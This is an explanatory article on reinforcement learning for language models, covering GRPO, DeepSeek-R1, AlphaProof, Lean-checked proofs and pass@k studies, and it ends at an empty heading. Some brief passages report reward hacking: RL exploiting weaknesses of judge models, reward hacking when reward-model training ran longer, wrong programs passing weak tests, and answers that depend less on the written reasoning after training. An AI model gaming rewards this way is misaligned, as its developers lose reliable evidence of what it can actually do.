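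Rafiee and Sutton use traffic lights to illustrate the difference between predicting and acting. A system that has learned the usual sequence of colors can predict the next one without knowing how to stop traffic or what to do when the light breaks. Their example concerns systems that learn from video. Text is a less extreme case because it contains many accounts of what people did and what happened next. A language model can learn from those accounts that pressing a button changes the light, but it can't try the button during pretraining.

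Patel answers that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. But the text used in pretraining can't improve with the learner. Patel's stronger answer is that by 2025, models pretrained on human text and then trained with reinforcement learning could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write working applications. He argues that nobody could have trained them to do this from scratch. These models also had rewards to pursue, so Sutton's complaint about missing goals applies mainly to pretraining.

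Sutton accepts that a system can have a real goal in mathematics, such as finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, while it has to learn the consequences of physical actions by observing them.

Sutton and Patel also disagree about how people learn. Sutton pointed to infants and squirrels, which learn by trying things and seeing what happens. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic hunters, who could not work out on their own all the steps needed to find, kill and safely eat a seal, so each generation had to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Both kinds of learning matter, and the example doesn't settle which one an artificial system should start with.

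Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he wrote that AI methods built on human knowledge tend to lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but that in practice researchers get locked into it. By 2026 he was describing language models as examples of both sides of this lesson, because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computing power but are eventually held back by the finite supply of human text. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

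Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast, Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning once people use it. Most chatbots' parameters stay fixed during use, although the coding company Cursor regularly updates some of its models with data from many users. Updating a model after every example tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

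Patel agrees that the lack of continual learning is a serious gap, but thinks developers may be able to add continual learning to language models, for instance by letting a model decide when to train itself on new material. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the suggestion that a whole system could keep learning even if its language model does not. Javed, by contrast, expects developers will have to train new models from scratch with different algorithms. One such algorithm would give every parameter its own learning rate, so that a new example changes only a small part of the network.

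Sutton and Silver, who wrote the essay, have since moved to new companies. Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

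## How do exact checks turn attempts into training material?

AlphaGo Zero could learn without anyone judging its moves because the rules of Go determined who had won. A language model can learn in a similar way from any problem whose answer a program can check. The score from such a fixed check is called a verifiable reward.

### From eight attempts to one update

Take the birdseed problem from the first section, where two of the model's eight attempts reached the correct answer. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, and the training program has to turn these rewards into changes to the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek does this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe in detail. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how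 much better it did than the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For the birdseed attempts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. An attempt's advantage determines how strongly the training program raises or lowers the probability of its tokens.

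| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success therefore counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model. The same happens if all eight succeed. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers add a tiny number to it or skip the group.)

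Groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail are common when a problem is much too easy or too hard for the model. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts gives it nothing to learn from is p^16 + (1 − p)^16. That chance is about 1 in 33,000 for a problem it solves half the time, 19% at a 10% success rate, and 85% at 1%. Most of the computing power used on very hard problems is therefore wasted, and the same becomes true of once-useful problems as the model learns to solve them nearly every time.

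GRPO also limits how far the model can move. The training program makes several updates from one batch of attempts, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. For each attempt with advantage A, GRPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the probability the current model gives to the attempt, divided by the probability the model gave it when writing it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a successful attempt more than 1.2 times as likely as it was when written brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

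An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from a partly finished attempt. This prediction is difficult when attempts are long, because the model making the attempt may later correct a mistake. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. In a test on mathematics problems in the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the older method came close to GRPO, but only after careful tuning.

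### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest test of this kind of training began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Developers normally train a pretrained model to imitate good answers before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. In the prompt, they told the model only to write some reasoning and then an answer.

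The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The team didn't use another model to judge the reasoning because they had found that large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit the weaknesses of such judges.

For each update, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which came to about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's score. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

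The attempts also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither reward depended on length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, one intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and began rechecking its work. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and report a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait" during training. A long attempt gives the model a chance to fix mistakes before it answers, and the accuracy reward depends only on that answer. When the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, both length and accuracy jumped.

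R1-Zero's style of reasoning came partly from its pretraining text, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek team believes this text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the ability was new.

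An exact check also tests only the answer, not the reasoning. DeepSeek's science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. Over many attempts, sound reasoning should earn the reward more often than guessing, but within any one group, a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a careful solution.

### Where the full R1 recipe used people

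R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument, and the model was poor at ordinary writing. DeepSeek built its public model, R1, in several stages to correct these problems. The table gives the share of AIME problems solved and the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model responds to general requests.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
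|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand edited examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with exact checks | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with exact checks and reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The few thousand examples used to train Dev1 came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept attempts with correct answers and a readable format, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more attempts in that style, and people checked the results. Training on this small set closed most of the gap between the base model's score of 15.6% and R1-Zero's score. Once developers have used a check to pick out good attempts, they can save them as ordinary training text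 for another model. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models this way, and they outperformed their original instruction-tuned versions.

About 600,000 of the 800,000 later examples were reasoning attempts by the model that had passed a check, though in some cases DeepSeek-V3 did the checking by comparing the attempt with a reference answer. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. For part of this material, DeepSeek reused some of V3's training data, and human annotators verified the reasoning that a model had added to it.

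In the last stage, reward models scored responses to general requests for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses in which DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, had chosen the better one. The team used these scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training led to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that the stages came in this order because preference scores became practical only after exact checks had made the reasoning reliable.

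People also wrote most of the problems. R1's training set included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, each with a reference answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. The model could use a method nobody had shown it, but it could earn a reward only if someone already knew the answer.

### How much reinforcement learning do models receive?

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took at most about 2% as much compute as its pretraining, not counting the extra compute needed to process very long attempts. If every attempt had reached the length limit, the model would have generated about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. Generating the tokens takes about a third as much compute as training on them, which raises the share from 1.4% to about 2%.

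Developers have since raised that share. DeepSeek reported that training its V3.2 model after pretraining, including with reinforcement learning, used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". The two companies weren't describing quite the same measure. Both statements date from 2025, and companies rarely publish the split for their strongest models, so the share in late 2026 could be higher.

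Each attempt in R1-Zero's training could run to tens of thousands of tokens but ended in one accuracy score, so a larger share of compute does not bring a proportional share of new information.

### Checking code with tests

For programming problems, the check is to run the model's code. R1's training data included 17,000 competition problems, in which a program must produce the right output for a set of hidden inputs within a time limit. Another 8,000 tasks came from bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task included faulty code and tests that it failed, and the model had to change the code so that all the tests passed.

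Good tests are harder to find than good problems. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two competition websites to make examples for R1 to imitate, but the sites don't publish their tests. So DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, including extreme ones such as a very long string of one repeated letter. It then ran solutions people had submitted to the websites, using the correct ones to identify invalid tests and the incorrect ones to find which remaining tests could catch mistakes.

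This filtering ties the tests to mistakes people have already made, and a model may make different ones. Developers also cannot test every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take over 500 years.

If a program fails on a fraction f of inputs, n random tests will all miss the error with probability (1 − f)^n. With 100 tests, a program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing. One that fails on 0.1% passes 90% of the time, and catching it with 95% probability takes about 3,000 random tests. Tests aimed at unusual inputs do much better than random ones if their writer thinks of the right inputs.

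Wrong programs pass tests often enough to change published results. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus expanded the tests for HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, about 80-fold. GPT-4's success rate fell from about 88% to below 80%. In reinforcement learning with only the original tests, the wrong programs that passed would have earned the same reward as correct ones.

Running tests also takes time. Guo and colleagues say that slow evaluation kept them from applying much reinforcement learning to software engineering, and that R1 improved little over DeepSeek-V3 on those tasks as a result.

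### AlphaProof

A proof covers every case at once, and a computer can check one if it is written in a formal language. Lean is a programming language in which people state theorems and prove them step by step. Each step is a *tactic*, a short command that changes what remains to be proved. Suppose the theorem is "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". The first tactic assumes that P and Q are true, leaving "Q and P" as the goal. A second tactic splits this goal into two, "Q" and "P", and each takes one more tactic to prove. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks the whole proof.

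Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the ideas behind AlphaZero to this setting. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean, discards those that fail and explores the promising lines most. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, every part needs a proof, so the search focuses on the one that looks hardest. Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favors short proofs.

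DeepMind pretrained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematics instead of starting it from random play. The pretraining covered 300 billion tokens for about 50 epochs, with parts of the text hidden and dropout used to limit overfitting. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which came to only about 5 million tokens.

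AlphaProof also needed problems to work on, because each theorem is a separate starting point, whereas every game of Go begins with the same empty board. People had written few competition-style problems in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting from about 2,500 examples by experts. The model turned roughly 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. On a set of 50 representative Olympiad problems, its translations were right 60% of the time. Even a wrong translation is a precise statement, so AlphaProof can learn by proving or disproving it.

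During the main training run, a scheduling program picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The scheduler favored statements that were new or that AlphaProof had solved only some of the time, much as GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results. It also gave more search time to statements on which earlier attempts had failed. Lean checked the outcomes, and the network learned to predict the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs. It did not train on failed attempts, whereas GRPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts. One training example in ten still came from the human proofs in Mathlib.

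Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. Hubert and colleagues instead report 300,000 human proof steps and 80 million machine-translated statements. The human figures could be compatible, since 100,000 proofs of three steps each would make 300,000 steps. But 80 million statements do not amount to 100 million proofs, especially since AlphaProof left some of them undecided. Silver and Sutton's contrast between scarce human proofs and abundant machine ones is fair, but their figures are not DeepMind's published counts.

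When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof uses its usual reinforcement learning to train on that problem and hundreds of thousands of variants. Gemini writes the variants, which include simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. Proofs of the easier variants gradually adapt the network to the hard problem. DeepMind tested this method on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 189 from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

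| Compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Doing this for the 258 Olympiad problems, at 500 TPU days each, would take 129,000 TPU days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning used.

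AlphaProof's best-known test was the 2024 Olympiad, which took place after DeepMind had frozen the system. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third. It then proved three of the five problems, each after two to three days of training on variants, but failed on both combinatorics problems. The three included the competition's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved.

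A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the systems together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, within the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. Human contestants get hours rather than days, so the medal comparison is better evidence of what the systems could prove than of how efficiently they proved it.

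### The computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026

Lean can check a proof of a problem that has no known solution, whereas every Olympiad problem has one before the contest begins. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, and wrote its results in Lean, as *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

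The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros except certain well-understood ones lie on a single line. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for over 160 years.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Lean's users certified the proof as correct the day after it was published.

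*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, sets out four conditions the proof had to meet. The first is that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can't check this, because it would also accept a correct proof of a misstated theorem. The formal statement used here came from Mathlib. People had added it well before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts had examined it carefully.

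The other conditions are mechanical. The code has to compile, and dozens of people confirmed that it does. The theorem at the end has to be exactly the one in Mathlib, and two independent tools compared them. The proof has to be valid, and several checkers accepted it. Outside programmers wrote some of these checkers in different languages, so they are unlikely to all share an error that would let an invalid proof pass.

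*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the proof had compiled without errors by the evening of the release. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking this is necessary because anyone could "prove" the hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, which rules out altered definitions. One independent checker checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

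A proof checker can validate a result that no person had produced, and do it far faster than anyone could read the proof. R1-Zero's mathematics check could not have done this, because it needed a reference answer. But the proof's validity is no evidence of how Anthropic trained Claude, because Lean would accept the same 17 million lines from a person or from a model trained only on human text.

A valid proof may also leave unclear what is new in it and how it relates to earlier research. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported a partial result by Claude on the zeros of the zeta function. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings, and two of the company's mathematicians studied the work to answer those two questions. Meanwhile, Claude and another employee checked the proof's validity by writing a Lean version, which passed one of the standard checking tools.

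Checked proofs can also become material for further work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants formalized the prime number theorem, a much older result about how common primes are. The smaller results they added to Lean's library are now available to anyone, which makes the next proof easier to write, and could also serve as training text. AlphaProof imitated only about 5 million tokens of human proof steps, so even at one token per line, the Riemann proof would be more than three times as large. Its size doesn't show how much a model would learn from it, since a correct proof can still be repetitive or needlessly long.

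## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) may already have solved most of the test's problems occasionally, and training made those rare successes common. If training can only make existing successes more common, its gains will stop once they have all become reliable.

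### Counting rare successes

Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For a model that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%.

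Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and the second in only 0.01%. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, but its average pass@256 falls from 99% to 51%.

### When base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions that other teams had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.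 Given up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures gave similar results.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Their test can detect new abilities when they exist. In that test, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

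They also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at 256 attempts was small at first. When the team compared six training algorithms on these problems, three finished slightly above the base model and three below. The clear decline came later, and the small training set may partly explain it. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times by step 450.

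A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including it. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24. But one of the two AIME solutions they print as correct examples uses a sound method and makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel. It gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

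Trained models can also give correct answers for poor reasons. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answer depended on the reasoning it wrote first. After reinforcement learning, that dependence fell on 19 of 40 puzzle tasks.

Longer training might also change the result. Yue and colleagues' longest run made about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems. To keep the model's attempts from becoming too alike, the team kept GRPO's drift penalty but periodically replaced the reference copy with a newer one. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. These are gains in pass@1, however, so more reliable use of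 old abilities could explain them.

Self-play has not clearly given models abilities beyond those of their base models. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) repeated the pass@k test on the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model both writes programming problems and solves them. At 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the self-play models scored higher when allowed few attempts per problem, but the base models scored higher when allowed many. The difference at many attempts was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve the range of problems the base model can solve better than ordinary training does.

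### Combining simple skills

New abilities are hard to detect in competition mathematics because the pretraining text contains so much of it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, used four artificial symbol systems instead. In one, modeled on the Enigma cipher machine, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and letters are combined by adding their numbers, wrapping around after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C therefore gives B, D, B.

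Researchers trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The base models had failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those previously failed chains at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was about 60%.

Wang and colleagues explain this by multiplying the success rates of individual steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step chain with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 70% raises that probability to 0.7^5, or 17%. The model has only improved at steps it already knew, but it now regularly completes a task it used to fail almost every time.

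Whether that is a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Some of the chains that Wang and colleagues count as newly solvable might therefore have counted as already solvable by the standard of Yue and colleagues' AIME test. With unlimited attempts, no ability would count as new, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The change still matters to someone who can make only ten attempts.

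Other researchers trained models directly on combined problems. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that models learned to combine known skills during reinforcement learning. They found that this ability carried over to a second task in which the models had practiced only the separate skills, and that next-token training on the same data did not produce it. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

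In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. Their accuracy on problems that called for a different kind of solution stayed near zero. Differences in tasks and training may partly explain why these results differ from the others. Wang and colleagues' chains repeat one kind of operation, and the models in *Composition-RL* practiced combining problems, whereas the *OMEGA* models had to combine two different skills without having practiced any combination.

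The studies conflict more directly on whether reinforcement learning can create whole strategies. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both, then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models that knew both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models that knew only one leveled off at about 50% to 60%, and none invented the other method. But *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which used an artificial language and known pretraining data, reports that reinforcement learning did build new strategies out of simple skills. The trained model solved problems that its base model rarely solved even with far more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

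The disagreement is partly about words. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count longer chains of known steps as an improvement to an old strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call the ability to combine steps a new skill. The rest of the disagreement may depend on the tasks. Artificial tasks let researchers know what a model has already seen, but they don't show how often large models build new strategies on ordinary problems. None of the models in these pass@k comparisons had more than 32 billion parameters.

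### Borrowing a trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the improvement within the responses. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a trained version of it and the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. In their main test, they compared the two models' most probable next tokens at each point in the same unfinished response. The base model continued the response as usual except where these tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, where they used the trained model's token instead.

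| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" forced in by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using the base model's own favorite at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The trained model's usual first word, "Alright", recovered 35% by itself, but most of the benefit came from later choices. In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording rather than signs of reflection such as "Wait".

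Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same gain without training, by sampling in a way that strongly favors responses that already have high probability under the base model. This did not consistently improve performance on the AIME problems. This result rules out only a simple kind of sharpening, because reinforcement learning favors correct responses, which may have low probability under the base model.

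With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model no longer had an advantage, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, but only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. The trained model's attempts resemble one another, with about 3 different openings in 16 responses, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. A trained model can therefore have learned useful choices even if its pass@256 is low. Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't show that those choices lead to solutions the base model could never have found.

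### At most one bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning depends on the base model partly because its rewards carry so little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it was right or wrong provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.14 at 2% and 0.01 at 0.1%. Near-certain success is just as uninformative, so 99.9% also gives 0.01.

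Next-token training provides far more information than a right-or-wrong reward. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 equals 2.8 bits per token. Most of that is unpredictability that no model could remove, and the remaining 0.22 bits or so is a rough measure of what a model can learn from each token. A 10,000-token text therefore offers about 2,200 bits, while an attempt of the same length offers at most one bit from its reward. The accuracy rewards for all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts came to less than a megabyte.

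Longer tasks yield even less information per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes a guess that OpenAI's o3 model wrote about a million tokens on each software task that takes people about an hour and a half. At that rate, training on such tasks would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens.

Yet reinforcement learning can improve a model noticeably within tens of steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests that this is because every bit it provides concerns whether the model completed the task, while most of the information in pretraining concerns other things. The essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives the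 model a target at every token. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* also reports that imitation does less well, improving the model early and then leveling off.

A few bits of relevant feedback are enough only if the base model is already close to succeeding, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Developers can bring the model closer with more pretraining on similar material or with worked solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on those solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while three rounds of the combined method raised it 9.8 points above that of the base models, with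 the new abilities coming at least partly from the teacher.

Training on easier problems can have the same effect without a teacher's solutions. Wang and colleagues' models learned single steps before they could complete chains of them, and AlphaProof trained on variants of a theorem before it could prove the original.

The number of bits also doesn't measure whether the information is available elsewhere. Trillions of tokens of text may repeat what people already know, but when the proof checker Lean accepts a proof that nobody has written before, it provides one bit of information that the text doesn't contain.

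## Where do new tasks and environments come from?

Reinforcement learning needs a steady stream of problems as well as a way to check answers. A proof checker, for example, can verify a proof, but somebody still has to supply the theorem. Each problem must be valid, meaning it has an answer the check will accept. The problems must vary, or the model will learn a single trick, and they must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model to learn from.

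A fixed source of problems meets the last condition only for a while. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, while keeping the model that wrote the questions fixed. The learner soon answered about 90% of them correctly, and its scores on two outside tests rose and then fell. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because its opponent improved whenever it did.

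### The parts of an environment

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, illustrate the parts of an environment with a short Python program for a word game like Wordle.

| Part | In the word game |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A secret five-letter word and six remaining guesses |
| Permitted actions | Guessing a word |
| Task | Find the secret word within six guesses |
| Check | Reward of 1 if the guess matches the secret word, otherwise 0 |
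| Reset | Choose a secret word and restore the six guesses |

After each guess, the program reports which letters are right. If the secret word is "trace" and the model guesses "grape", it learns that R, A and E are in the correct places and that the word contains no G or P. The model can use this feedback in its next guess, which it could not do in a task with only one question and one answer.

The reset lets the model play thousands of times. If it didn't restore the six guesses, later attempts would fail whatever the model did. Given the same random seed, the reset also restores the same secret word, so differences in reward come from the guesses and not from an easier word.

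### Built, converted or generated

People can write environments by hand. RLVE, a 2025 collection, has 400 of them, with adjustable difficulty. According to press reports cited by Liu and colleagues, startups had raised at least $100 million to supply environments, and major AI laboratories were considering budgets of over $1 billion a year for them. The laboratories' actual spending may be quite different.

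Developers can also turn existing material into tasks and environments, as DeepSeek did with bug reports from GitHub. AgentScaler sorted thousands of real software interfaces by subject and built simulated tools from them, and WebScale-RL extracted problems from ordinary web text. Conversion saves much of the work, but it depends on what people have already made.

Models can generate environments in much larger numbers. In one training run, Liu and colleagues' system produced 24 games at a time and replaced them 100 times. That makes up to 2,400 games, six times as many as RLVE contains. The difficulty is making sure the games work and are worth playing.

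### A model that sets its own problems

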